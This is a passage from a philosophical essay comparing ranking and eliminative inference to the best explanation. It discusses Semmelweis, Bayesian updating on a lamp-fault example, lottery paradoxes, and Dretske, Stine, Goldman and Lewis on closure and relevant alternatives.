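Refuting five hypotheses did not show that a sixth was true, because Semmelweis's contemporaries had suggested many other causes, including poor ventilation and long labours, and there could have been more. The handwashing test avoided this problem because it did not depend on a complete list of possible causes. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton calls the investigation a near perfect example of John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes.

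Mill's *method of difference* compares two situations, one where an effect occurs and one where it does not. If they differ in only one respect, that respect is the cause, or part of it. Nothing the two situations share can explain the difference, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the ward's water supply stayed the same while the deaths fell, the water does not explain the fall. Bird regards the method as a special case of inference to the only explanation, in which a researcher establishes Selection and Falsification together.

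It is hard to be sure that only one thing changed. Semmelweis knew this and insisted that his clinic had made no other change, however small, that could explain the fall in deaths. Even then, the method cannot distinguish between possible causes that the researcher cannot vary separately. Norton thinks the experiment showed that cadaveric material was the cause, but Semmelweis varied only whether the students washed their hands, so Bird's more cautious reading is better.

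A *randomized controlled trial* applies the same idea to people, who differ in many ways. Researchers decide at random who receives a treatment, so age, diet, genes and other factors, including unmeasured ones, tend to balance out between the groups. In a large enough trial, chance is very unlikely to produce a big difference in outcome, which leaves the treatment as the explanation.

Woodward uses such trials to argue against ranking. Suppose X and Y are correlated, and we know that Y does not cause X. X may cause Y, or an unknown Z may cause both. Scientists do not accept the first hypothesis just because it is simpler, needing only one causal connection and no extra variable. They take Z seriously and, if they can, run a randomized experiment to rule it out. The example works against simplicity as a general rule, but a defender of ranking could reply that our experience of misleading correlations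 already makes the simpler hypothesis less plausible.

Like the handwashing test, trials can show that a treatment works without showing how. For a long time doctors had strong evidence that aspirin relieves pain but, as Woodward notes, no evidence about how it does. Ruling out every other explanation of why the treated patients felt better did not rule out any of the possible mechanisms.

Where researchers cannot intervene, they may have to wait for the right observation. In 1981 American doctors reported a rare pneumonia and an unusual skin cancer in young gay men. Early explanations included recreational drugs and an immune system worn down by repeated infections. In 1982 the disease, soon called AIDS, appeared in haemophiliacs and in people who had received blood transfusions, including a twenty-month-old baby. Bird argues that these cases refuted almost any explanation based on a way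 of life, because the patients shared no habits that set them apart from everyone else. The cases in haemophiliacs also counted against bacteria as the cause, since manufacturers filtered bacteria out of the clotting agent that haemophiliacs took.

A virus was now the likely cause, but some other agent small enough to pass through a filter could still have been responsible. Bird does not think doctors knew the cause yet. They established it only after Luc Montagnier isolated a particular virus in 1983. The earlier eliminations were still useful because they made it worthwhile for him to look for one.

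### Saving a refuted hypothesis

The philosopher Alex Broadbent doubts that Semmelweis refuted even the priest hypothesis. In a passage that Bird quotes, he suggests that the priest's effect on the women might have been delayed, so that Semmelweis did not wait long enough for deaths to fall, or that the women might have found the priest's sudden absence as alarming as his visits. Both explanations are consistent with what happened. Broadbent concludes that rerouting the priest made the hypothesis "incredibly unlovely" but did not show that it was false. If so, Semmelweis was ranking explanations even when he rejected this one.

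This is an instance of the *Duhem–Quine problem*, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis seldom predicts anything without *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that frightened women would recover soon after the priest stopped coming. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. Quine held that we can keep any statement if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs.

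Bird replies briefly that such doubts are exaggerated, especially in Quine's version, and that the priest hypothesis was clearly false, since deaths did not fall in the priest's absence. His verdict on the case is reasonable, but it does not explain why we should blame the hypothesis rather than the auxiliary assumption.

Part of an answer comes from treating the problem as a matter of degree. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) replaces the choice between rejecting one or the other with the question of how much a failed prediction counts against each. Let H be the priest hypothesis, with a probability of 0.5, and let A be the assumption that the effect would wear off quickly, with an independent probability of 0.9. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

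| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If H and A together guarantee a fall in deaths, and deaths do not fall, then H and A cannot both be true. The three remaining cases had a combined probability of 0.55. If the result was equally likely in each, H now has a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and A has a probability of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Because H has lost most of its support and A has lost little, someone with good independent reasons for an auxiliary assumption should put most of the blame on the hypothesis.

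Nine per cent is more than zero, so Broadbent is right that the test alone did not strictly falsify H. But Semmelweis could have tested the excuses too. If he had let the priest return to his old route while the students went on washing, and deaths had stayed low for years, neither a delayed effect nor alarm at the priest's absence would have saved the hypothesis. Even without that test, anyone who believes in the delay must suppose that it happened to end when the students began to wash. Further tests can thus make an elimination as secure as the situation requires, though each will rely on assumptions of its own.

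### Contradiction and evidential debt

Changing an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew all the large planets. Mercury posed a similar problem, because its orbit turned slowly in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the matter that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the night sky, was pulling on the planet. In 1915 Einstein explained the motion without such matter, using his new theory of gravity, general relativity.

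Seeliger's proposal had what Norton calls an *evidential debt*, which a theory takes on when it can fit the evidence only by adding assumptions for which there is no evidence. In his view, a losing rival in science either contradicts the evidence or takes on a debt that the favoured theory avoids. Later evidence can remove a debt, as it did in 1846 when astronomers saw Neptune, the planet they had assumed in order to explain Uranus's orbit. Norton argues that if there had been enough matter near the Sun, Seeliger's explanation would have been perfectly acceptable, and elegance could not have saved Einstein's theory.

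The same distinction applies to Fisher's suggestion that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Woodward observes that if smoke causes cancer in the lungs, heavier smokers should get more cancer, and filtered cigarettes may reduce the risk. If both turn out to be true, Fisher's supporters can still say that some variants of the gene make people smoke more and also raise their risk, while others make people prefer filters and also lower it. But the original suggestion gave no reason to expect such variants, so the gene hypothesis can survive only by adding a new assumption for each new finding.

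Norton's account falls between Bird's and Broadbent's. It explains why scientists reject the delayed effects of a priest without appealing to how lovely that explanation is, and it allows that some rejected rivals are consistent with the evidence. It therefore supports Bird only in part. A hypothesis in debt may still be true, so Falsification does not hold for it, and a scientist who prefers the theory with fewer debts is still ranking theories. But she can use the debt to decide what to investigate. If she measures the matter near the Sun and finds too little, Seeliger's explanation goes from unsupported to false.

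Preferring one theory to another also does not amount to accepting it. Norton thinks the weak point of these inferences is the step from "better than its rivals" to "best of all", because it usually rests on an unstated assumption that no other theory could do better.

### Darwin and Thomson reread

If scientists reason by elimination, some famous examples of inference to the best explanation need a different description. Darwin wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts "in so satisfactory a manner" as natural selection does. Philosophers often quote this as a clear case of ranking explanations. Woodward thinks it equally plausible that Darwin was denying that any other theory could both explain the facts and be true. On this reading, organs without a function refute the rival theory of separate creation. One of Darwin's examples is the upland goose, which has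 webbed feet but rarely goes near water.

Woodward's other example is J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays, which travel through a glass tube from its negative terminal when most of the air has been pumped out. Thomson found that the rays carry negative charge and that electric and magnetic forces bend them just as they would bend negatively charged bodies. He wrote that he could see "no escape from the conclusion" that the rays consist of charged particles. Douven reads this as inference to the best explanation, but Thomson's words suggest he thought he had only one explanation left.

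Norton's more detailed account of both episodes partly supports Woodward. Thomson's main opponent, Philipp Lenard, thought the rays were a process in the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. A uniform field would not bend waves in the ether, so the bending refuted Lenard's theory. But Thomson's argument for particles looks less secure in hindsight, because quantum theory soon gave electrons some of the properties of waves, a possibility that the choice between particle and wave had left out.

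Darwin's case fits elimination less well. Webbed feet on a goose that does not swim contradict separate creation only if a creator would never give an animal a useless feature. Darwin relied on this assumption repeatedly, but when he discussed the eye he asked whether we have any right to assume that a creator's mind works like ours. His own theory also faced difficulties, since it needed a very old Earth, which the physicist William Thomson disputed, and intermediate forms that nobody had found. So Darwin was partly weighing one set of difficulties against another, which is better described as ranking.

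Woodward's general case does not depend on how we read Darwin. Defenders of ranking often say that scientists need it because many theories will fit whatever evidence they have. Woodward replies that if this were common, we would find many worked-out theories that fit the evidence as well as the accepted ones and that scientists reject only because they explain it less well. In many fields there are none. For example, he knows of no credible alternative to the hypothesis that genes consist of DNA.

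Woodward also lowers the standard the surviving hypothesis must meet. Strictly speaking, Newton's theory of gravity is false, so requiring exact truth would eliminate it along with its old rivals. But it correctly describes how the planets' motions depend on their masses and distances, as long as gravity is fairly weak and speeds are far below that of light. Woodward calls such a theory "effective" within its domain. In the published version of his argument, he restates Bird's schema so that the list contains the hypotheses that would explain the fact if they were effectively valid. He also allows theoretical assumptions, as well as observations, to rule rivals out.

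This helps most in fields where scientists can say how far a theory holds. Bird's 2022 book *Knowing Science* treats elimination as the route to knowledge and ranking as a fallback. In a review of the same name, Jhun (2025) doubts that this picture suits less orderly sciences. Economists often build models around a single "representative agent" who stands in for everyone in the economy. These models start from assumptions that are not quite true, and their results may not be quite true either. When such a model makes a bad prediction, it is hard to tell whether the failure refutes its main idea or only one of its simplifications.

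### Testing theories of gravity by the class

Physics offers the most systematic eliminations. Woodward points to the *parametrized post-Newtonian* framework, which physicists use to compare general relativity with other theories of gravity. The framework describes each theory by a small set of numbers that experiments can measure. One of them, γ, represents how strongly a mass curves the space around it. As Will, in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, shows, a ray of light that just grazes the Sun should bend by about

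½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds,

where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. General relativity sets γ at 1 and so predicts 1.75 arcseconds. A theory with γ at 0 predicts half as much. A precise measurement close to 1.75 therefore eliminates every theory in the framework whose γ is far from 1, including theories that nobody has yet written down. The Sun also delays light that passes near it, and because the delay depends on γ too, it provides a separate check.

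Woodward thinks physicists can repeat this procedure with other principles and parameters until one theory is left, as he believes they did with general relativity. In his May 2026 talk *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, Chris Smeenk argues that this leaves out most of what makes the elimination work. Each kind of test applies only to certain conditions, such as the weak gravity of the solar system, and more than one theory can pass it. Any theory that has the same values as general relativity for γ and the other parameters will pass every solar-system test that measures them, whatever it implies about colliding black holes or the early universe.

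Only tests under other conditions can break such ties. Physicists have similar frameworks for pairs of orbiting stars and for the expansion of the universe, and they can now use gravitational waves as well. Two theories that make the same predictions about the Sun may make different predictions about one of these. The structure of a theory connects these tests, because the same equations determine how light bends near the Sun and how two dense stars spiral together. Physicists therefore cannot adjust a theory to fit one result without changing what it predicts elsewhere. Smeenk holds that physicists eliminate rivals mostly through these connections, and that Woodward's version of the schema neglects them.

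Physicists rely on the candidate theory to determine which conditions count as separate and how a result in one bears on another. Smeenk warns that the elimination is fragile where the theory provides few connections between them. The theory can also affect which signals researchers are able to find. LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, searches its data for matches to signal patterns worked out in advance. Patton (2020) discusses a concern, raised by the physicists Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius, that these patterns assume general relativity accurately describes what the search detects. If so, a match is weaker evidence against rival theories than it appears, because nobody was looking for the signals that the rivals predict. Yunes and Pretorius responded with the broader "parametrized post-Einsteinian" framework, which relaxes the assumption so that researchers can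 test for departures from Einstein's theory.

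## Probable explanations and known ones

Each time Ruth ruled out a fault in her lamp, the faults she had not ruled out became more probable. Bayes' rule, which follows from the basic laws of probability, gives the size of the increase:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E).

Pr(H) is the *prior* probability of the hypothesis, its probability before the evidence came in. The rule multiplies the prior by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence, then divides the result by Pr(E), the overall probability of the evidence. To find Pr(E), one does the same multiplication for every competing hypothesis, including H, and adds up the products. These hypotheses must cover all the possibilities, so they have to include a *catch-all hypothesis* that the true explanation is none of those listed.

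### Ruth's lamp in numbers

Suppose exactly one thing is wrong with the lamp. Given the bulb's age and the flicker, Ruth starts with a probability of 0.60 for a blown bulb, 0.25 for a tripped fuse, 0.10 for a loose plug and 0.05 for something else. Any of these faults would certainly keep the lamp dark, so the darkness alone does not change the probabilities.

She turns on the ceiling light, which runs off the same fuse, and it works. This rules out a tripped fuse, while the other three hypotheses predict it. The overall probability of the result was therefore 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75, and the probability of a blown bulb rises to 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Then she pushes the plug in firmly and the lamp stays dark, which rules out a loose plug. If the catch-all predicted both results as well as a blown bulb did, the probability of a blown bulb is now about 0.92, and the catch-all has the remaining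 0.08.

Finally she fits a new bulb, and the lamp lights. This was certain to happen if the old bulb had blown. Most of the faults in the catch-all, such as a broken cable, would have stopped the new bulb from lighting, but a few would not, such as the old bulb being loose in its socket. If the lamp had a 5 per cent chance of lighting under the catch-all as a whole, the probability that the old bulb had blown is now 0.92/(0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08), or about 0.996.

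| | Blown bulb | Tripped fuse | Loose plug | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In her chair | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The ceiling light works | 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The plug is firm | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A new bulb lights | 0.996 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

Ranking the explanations needs only the first row, where the bulb is the most probable at 0.60. The next two rows show the effect of eliminating the fuse and the plug. When Ruth ruled them out, their combined probability of 0.35 went to the remaining explanations in proportion to the probabilities they already had. A blown bulb was therefore twelve times as probable as something else both before and after the checks. Ruth had become much more confident in the bulb without finding any evidence that favoured it over the faults she had not thought of.

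The new bulb provided that evidence. It made a blown bulb about 240 times as probable as an unlisted fault, because most unlisted faults would have kept any bulb dark. It would also have ruled out the other listed faults, since no bulb lights with the fuse tripped or the plug loose. If Ruth had fitted the new bulb first, without touching the plug, she would have reached a probability of 0.996 in one step. Her earlier checks were useful mainly for showing that a new bulb was worth fetching. Similarly, Bird thinks that Semmelweis's eliminations made his hypothesis likely, but that he came to know it only through the handwashing.

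All these figures depend on the 0.05 that Ruth set aside for faults she had not thought of. She doesn't need that figure to compare two hypotheses, because Pr(E) is the same for both and cancels out. To say how probable either one is, she needs Pr(E), which depends partly on how well explanations nobody has formulated would predict the evidence. Dellsén concludes that scientists can usually learn from ranking which of two explanations is more probable, but not how probable it is. That is often enough for choosing a working hypothesis, but a government deciding what to do about global warming needs to know that the theory is probably true, not just more probable than its rivals. Ruth can at least estimate from years of experience with lamps how often the fault is something unexpected.

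### When the best explanation is probably false

The best explanation can still be more likely false than true. If three rival explanations predict the evidence equally well and have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first is the best, but there is a 0.6 probability that one of the other two is true. The *disjunction objection* to inference to the best explanation is based on such cases.

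McCain and Poston argue in *Dispelling the Disjunction Objection to Explanatory Inference* (2019) that the objection fails. According to Dellsén, their answer is that we should infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough. He doubts that this works, and he seems to be right if "good" refers to virtues such as scope and simplicity. Three diagnoses can each explain a patient's symptoms very well even though only one is correct, and the existence of the others doesn't make any of them a worse explanation. If "good enough" instead means "more probable than all the rivals together", the condition answers the objection. But then ranking the explanations isn't enough to decide what to infer, because a reasoner also has to know how probable the best one is.

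Eliminating a rival helps more here. If evidence refutes one of the two weaker explanations, the probability of the best one rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, which makes it more likely to be true than false.

The objection also assumes that believing something requires considering it more likely to be true than not, as van Fraassen says in a passage that Schupbach (2014) quotes. If van Fraassen is wrong, someone could reasonably believe an explanation with a probability of 0.4.

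### How much confidence a belief needs

On a common view, often called the Lockean thesis after John Locke, it is rational to believe something exactly when its probability reaches a certain threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, Ruth may believe that the bulb has blown once she has checked the plug, but not while she is still in her chair or when she has checked only the fuse.

Thresholds create a difficulty because small risks add up, as they do across the premises of a Holmesian inference. Two beliefs can each reach the threshold while their combination falls short of it. *Against Belief Closure* uses the extreme case of a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one winner and a threshold of 0.999. It is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it were always rational to combine one's beliefs, it would also be rational to believe that all thousand tickets will lose, even though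 one must win. Anyone who accepts a threshold below certainty therefore has to deny that it is always rational to combine rational beliefs.

The threshold for belief may also be lower than philosophers tend to assume. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that believing something only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Part of their evidence is that "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that the speaker believes it won't, but "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it won't. People therefore use "believe" differently from words for strong confidence. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that English has several other expressions for attributing belief that don't follow this pattern. He argues that even if "believe" and "think" refer to something weak,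 people may also have an ordinary notion of strong belief.

Holguín (2022) goes further in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* and argues that it can be rational to think something while giving it an arbitrarily low probability. Roughly, to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand. Quillien (2025) illustrates such guesses in *Experimenting With Guesses* with a five-horse race. Ajax has a 40 per cent chance of winning, Benji 38, Cody 18, Dusty 3 and Ember 1. "Ajax" is a good guess and so is "Ajax or Benji or Cody", but "Cody or Ember" is a terrible one, because it leaves out two horses that are each more likely to win than Cody.

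What people should think then depends on the question. Suppose one of three faults has put out a lamp, and a blown bulb is the most probable, at 0.4. The bulb is the best guess about which fault is responsible, but the best guess about whether the bulb has blown is that it has not. Someone who believes the best explanation in Holguín's sense is answering the first kind of question, so the disjunction objection does not show that she is irrational.

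This makes it much easier for ranking to justify belief, but only because it treats belief as a much smaller commitment. In *Thinking and being sure*, Goodman and Holguín (2022) distinguish what we think from what we are sure of, and argue that the two relate to action differently. Before she leaves her chair, Ruth can think that the bulb has blown, and she can go to fetch another on that basis. But she is not yet sure, and it would be rash to throw the old bulb away. Philosophers who disagree about whether ranking justifies belief may therefore mean different attitudes by "belief". Even someone who accepts that a best guess is a belief can still ask what more knowledge requires.

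### A ticket that will probably lose

Ruth also has one ticket in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but she has not heard the result. The probability that her ticket has lost is 0.999, higher than the 0.996 she gives to the blown bulb. Yet many people who would say she knows that the bulb has blown would deny that she knows that her ticket has lost, even if it has.

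If they are right, a true belief does not become knowledge just by being probable enough. Any threshold low enough to admit the belief about the bulb would also admit the one about the ticket. A threshold of 0.9995 would exclude both, but it would still admit the belief about a ticket in a million-ticket lottery.

Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, finds the same puzzle throughout everyday life. In one of his examples, which Speaks (2006) discusses in *The Lottery Paradox*, people of modest means will normally say they know they won't have enough money for an African safari this year. It follows that they won't win a large lottery prize this year, but few of them would claim to know that. If people always know what they can see follows from what they know, then either they don't know they won't have enough money for the safari, or they do know they won't win a large prize.

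Philosophers disagree about whether the belief that a given lottery ticket will lose is even justified. Olsson (2006) begins *Levi and the Lottery* with two opposed quotations. Henry Kyburg thought it as rational to accept that a given ticket will not win as to accept any statistical hypothesis, while Isaac Levi thought it as rational to suspend judgement about a fair lottery as about anything. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, defends the traditional view that a belief is justified if the evidence makes it likely enough. On this view, a lottery player can justifiably believe that she has lost, but she does not know it.

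Bird uses the lottery to make the same distinction. If a ticket is one of a thousand, we have good reason to believe that it will lose, but we do not know that it will. Similarly, he thinks, ranking explanations can show that one is well supported. But when we can only rank, he says, we cannot know that the loveliest hypothesis is true, because we do not yet know that an unlovely competitor is false.

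The lottery does not establish that conclusion. The best explanation has something in its favour that its rivals lack, whereas nothing distinguishes Ruth's ticket from the other 999, and Bird does not press the comparison. His argument about the competitor also assumes that we must know the competitor is false *before* we can know that the best explanation is true. A defender of ranking can answer that we may learn both at once. If Ruth's evidence were good enough for her to know that the bulb has blown, it would also be good enough for her to know that the sole fault is not in the fuse.

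### What would need explaining

To better account for the difference between the bulb and the ticket, we need to identify what Ruth's evidence about the bulb provides besides a high probability. Dana Nelkin and Martin Smith both think the answer involves explanation.

Nelkin (2000), in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality*, separates two puzzles. The first is that we seem to know that a ticket will lose, even though we know that some ticket will win and that ours is no different from the rest. The second is that it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and rational to believe that one of them will win, though these beliefs contradict each other. Her solution to both is that a high statistical probability never entitles anyone to believe outright that a ticket has lost, only that it has very probably lost. Ruth's reasons have no connection with what happened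 to her ticket, and she would have had the same reasons if it had won. With the bulb, she can suppose that the fact she believes produced her evidence, because the bulb's having blown explains why the lamp went dark and why a new bulb made it light.

Smith also denies that lottery beliefs are justified, and thinks that justification differs from likelihood. In *What Else Justification Could Be* he compares this difference to the one between a law that holds other things being equal and a mere statistical generalisation. In *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020) he holds that someone has justification to believe a proposition if it is true in the most normal situations in which her evidence is true. Normality here depends on what calls for explanation rather than on frequency, so Tim can normally be home by six even if he is usually late, as long as his being late calls for an explanation.

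If Ruth's ticket has won, nothing special needs explaining, because some ticket had to win, but if the new bulb lit although the old one was sound, there must be an explanation, such as a loose connection. Smith can therefore say that Ruth is justified in believing that the bulb has blown but not that the ticket has lost, even though the ticket is more likely to have lost than the bulb is to have blown. He also avoids the contradiction that troubled the defender of thresholds. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith argues that we should give up lottery beliefs and keep the principle that we may believe whatever follows from our justified beliefs.

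If Ruth had to stake her savings on one of the two beliefs, she should choose the one about the ticket, because it is four times less likely to be false. It seems odd that, on Smith's view, she should bet on the belief she should not hold. Smith has to treat the odds as a guide to betting and something else as a guide to belief. McGlynn's simpler view avoids this separation.

Nelkin's diagnosis partly supports ranking. Even in her chair, Ruth has a hypothesis that would explain the dark lamp and the flicker, so she is not relying on probability alone. But a tripped fuse would also explain the dark lamp, and Nelkin's condition does not explain what Ruth still lacks when the bulb hypothesis has a probability of only 0.60. The diagnosis also counts against an easy way to complete an elimination. If Ruth tests the fuse and the plug and then dismisses everything else because unlisted faults are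 rare, that last step rests on a bare statistic, as her belief about the ticket does.

Smith's account does more to explain why Ruth should get up and test the lamp. Tripped fuses and blown bulbs are both ordinary events, so at first a tripped fuse would not need much more explaining than a blown bulb. It would once the ceiling light has come on, because something would have to explain how a light on the same fuse could still work. But Smith does not require her to refute every rival. After all her tests, the catch-all still has a probability of 0.004, and she can be justified in setting it aside because any fault it contains would be surprising and need explaining. Harman's passer-by dismissed the hidden tubes in Omar's neck in much the same way. If Smith is right, comparing explanations can sometimes justify disbelieving a rival that we have no direct evidence against.

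### Parked cars

Jonathan Vogel's cases make it harder to treat lotteries as a special case. *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990) discusses a man who has parked his car on a nearby street and seems to know where it is. Then someone asks whether he knows that nobody has stolen it. Thieves take a few cars every day, and he has no particular reason to think that his is not among them. He may well admit that he does not know, and then he can hardly go on claiming to know where the car is. We can raise the same question about much of what we think we know about things out of our sight.

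The parked car is a difficult case for anyone who appeals to explanation to account for our reluctance to say that people know they will lose a lottery. A theft would need explaining, since a thief would have had to choose that car and get past its locks. By Smith's standard, the owner is therefore justified in believing that the car is still there, yet people hesitate to say that he knows it. Smith can reply that his account is about justification and that knowledge requires something further, but the lottery was supposed to help us find that further requirement.

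Ruth's belief about the bulb can also be framed as a lottery. Of a thousand people with exactly her evidence, about four would have an old bulb that had not blown, so she is as likely to be wrong as someone who believes their ticket will lose in a thousand-ticket lottery with four winners. She can get evidence about her particular bulb by screwing it back in tightly, and the owner of the car can get evidence about his car by looking out of the window. Until then, they can rely only on how rarely such things go wrong.

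Vogel's cases therefore favour elimination over ranking, but they also make elimination very demanding. The man at the window may be looking at another car of the same model and colour, and a few people in his position do make that mistake. If he has to rule this out too, he can read the number plate, but thieves sometimes copy plates. He can know where his car is only if he doesn't need evidence against every possibility.

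## Which rivals knowledge requires us to rule out

Discussions of which possibilities a person must rule out often begin with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A father takes his son to the zoo, sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells the boy that they are zebras. He seems to know that they are. But mules cleverly painted as zebras would look the same to him, and he has not checked for paint. In a passage that Vogel quotes, Dretske grants that painted mules are not a very plausible explanation of what the father sees, but he doesn't think the father knows it is false.

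These judgements conflict with *closure*, the principle that whoever knows one thing, and competently deduces another from it, knows the second thing too. The father can easily deduce that a zebra is not a mule, painted or otherwise. If closure holds, these three claims cannot all be true:

1. The father knows that the animals are zebras.
2. If he knows that they are zebras, he can also know that they are not painted mules.
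3. He cannot know that they are not painted mules.

A sceptic accepts the second and third claims and concludes that the father does not know he is looking at zebras. The same reasoning threatens almost everything we think we know. If someone has hands, she is not a handless being whom a demon has tricked into thinking she has them. So if she cannot know that she is not such a being, it seems she cannot know that she has hands. *Contextualism and the Problem of the External World* (2014) treats scepticism as a puzzle of this form, in which each claim is plausible and every obvious answer must deny one of them.

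The puzzle matters for the choice between ranking and elimination because the painted mule is a rival explanation of what the father sees. Two rivals cannot both be true, so if closure holds, anyone who knows that one explanation is true can also know that its rivals are false. Defenders of ranking and elimination can both accept this, but they disagree about what it takes to know that a rival is false.

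### Denying closure

Dretske rejects the second claim. He holds that knowledge requires a *conclusive reason*, one that would not have held if the belief had been false. The father's reason is the way the animals look. This reason is conclusive because if they had not been zebras, the zoo would have kept some other animal in the pen, or none, and he would have seen something different. But as *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* explains, he has no conclusive reason to believe that they are not painted mules, because painted mules would have looked the same to him. On Dretske's view, he knows that they are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

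Keith DeRose has pointed out that if Dretske is right, the father could truthfully tell his son, "I know those are zebras, but I don't know that they aren't mules painted to look like zebras." DeRose calls such sentences "abominable conjunctions". Dretske could answer that a sentence can sound terrible and still be true, but it is hard to see what the son should conclude from this one.

Dretske's condition is also too easy to meet. Suppose Ruth's bulb has blown and nothing else is wrong with her lamp. If the bulb had been sound, the lamp would have lit, so the darkness alone is a conclusive reason for believing that the bulb has blown. Ruth would meet the condition without investigating, or even comparing this explanation with a rival such as a tripped fuse. Yet she would have no conclusive reason to believe that the fuse had not tripped, since a tripped fuse would also have left the lamp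 dark. Rejecting closure thus makes it possible to know that an explanation is correct while having no reason to reject its most obvious rival.

### Keeping the alternatives fixed

Dretske also helped to introduce the idea of a *relevant alternative*, a possibility that a person must rule out, and may not ignore, to know something. To know that an animal in a zoo is a zebra, one normally has to know that it is not an antelope or a gazelle. In *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, Stine (1976) accepts this idea but argues that it supports closure. Dretske leaves painted mules out of the alternatives when he asks whether the father knows that the animals are zebras, but includes them when he asks whether the father knows that they are not painted mules. Stine compares this to changing the meaning of a word in the middle of an argument.

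If the alternatives stay the same, closure holds. The father knows both that the animals are zebras and that they are not painted mules when painted mules are not a relevant alternative, and he knows neither when they are. So in ordinary circumstances he knows that the animals are not painted mules even if he has no evidence for this. Stine accepts this result because she thinks we can know some things without evidence. In her view, saying that he knows it sounds odd only because it suggests that somebody had a reason to suspect paint. She compares this to a remark discussed by the philosopher Paul Grice. A man who knows that his wife is in the kitchen would mislead people by saying that she is in the kitchen or the bedroom, but what he said would be true.

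This answer depends on what makes an alternative relevant. Stine counts a possibility as relevant only when there is some reason to think it *is* true. Some reason to think that it *could* be true is not enough, because that weaker test might make even an evil demon relevant. She admits that people set different standards for "some reason" in the street and in a law court, and that a philosopher may set an extreme one. She thinks such a philosopher cannot be refuted but is wrong to accuse everyone else of speaking loosely.

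Facts about a person's surroundings can also make an alternative relevant, even if she is unaware of them. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside when he clearly sees a real barn and says that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look just like real barns from the road. Most people would say that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, but would want to take that back once they learned about the fakes.

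Goldman explains the change by treating knowledge as the ability to tell the truth apart from the relevant alternatives. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street but cannot tell her from her identical twin, Trudy. If Trudy is a relevant alternative, Sam does not know that he is seeing Judy. The object beside the road could have been a fake even in an ordinary district, but the fakes nearby make this a possibility that Henry has to rule out. Since he has never heard of them, the "reason to think" that Stine requires cannot be a reason that Henry himself has.

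It isn't clear how near the fakes have to be to matter. Goldman asks about a case where they exist only in Sweden, or where a single one once stood there. Stine thinks these would probably not be relevant. Goldman suspects that the meaning of "know" may not settle such questions, and that the answer may depend partly on who is speaking. For example, a speaker who has just left a class on Descartes's demon may take seriously possibilities that she would not otherwise have thought of.

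Henry's case is a problem for ranking, because a real barn is the best explanation of what he sees and he is justified in believing it, yet he lacks knowledge. Similar luck can also undermine the elimination of a rival. Suppose Ruth assumes, without checking, that the ceiling light and desk lamp in her flat share a fuse. They do, but in most of the other flats in her building they are on separate fuses. When the ceiling light comes on, she correctly concludes that the fuse has not tripped. Like Henry, she is right by luck, because the same test would have misled her in those other flats.

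### Lewis's rules for ignoring possibilities

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive Knowledge*, tries to say exactly which alternatives we may ignore. He starts by observing that it sounds contradictory to say, "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." On his definition, a person S knows that P if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except for those that we are properly ignoring. "We" are the people discussing what S knows, so detectives can truly say that a suspect knew about a blackmail plot, even if the suspect is a sceptical philosopher who never ignores anything.

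Lewis has a strict idea of elimination. S's evidence eliminates a possibility only if S's perceptual experience and memory would have been different in it. The father's experience does not eliminate painted mules, and nobody's experience eliminates a perfectly deceptive demon. Nearly everything therefore depends on which possibilities we may properly ignore, and he gives these rules:

| Rule | What we may or may not ignore | Example |
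|---|---|---|
| Actuality | We may never ignore what is actually the case | If the animals are painted mules, the father does not know that they are zebras |
| Belief | We may not ignore a possibility to which S gives, or ought to give, a high enough degree of belief; less is enough when a mistake would be disastrous | Jurors may ignore the idea that a trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was a great dog trainer |
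| Resemblance | We may not ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles one that another rule forbids us to ignore | Someone who reads a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right does not know the time, because he might have looked a little earlier |
| Reliability | We may normally assume that perception, memory and testimony are working | We may ignore the possibility that S is hallucinating |
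| Method | We may normally assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of our evidence is true | We may ignore the possibility that an unusual sample has misled a survey |
| Conservatism | We may normally ignore what people around us ignore, if everyone expects everyone else to ignore it | We may ignore the possibility that zoos paint their mules |
| Attention | If we are thinking about a possibility, we are not ignoring it | Once somebody mentions painted mules, they count |

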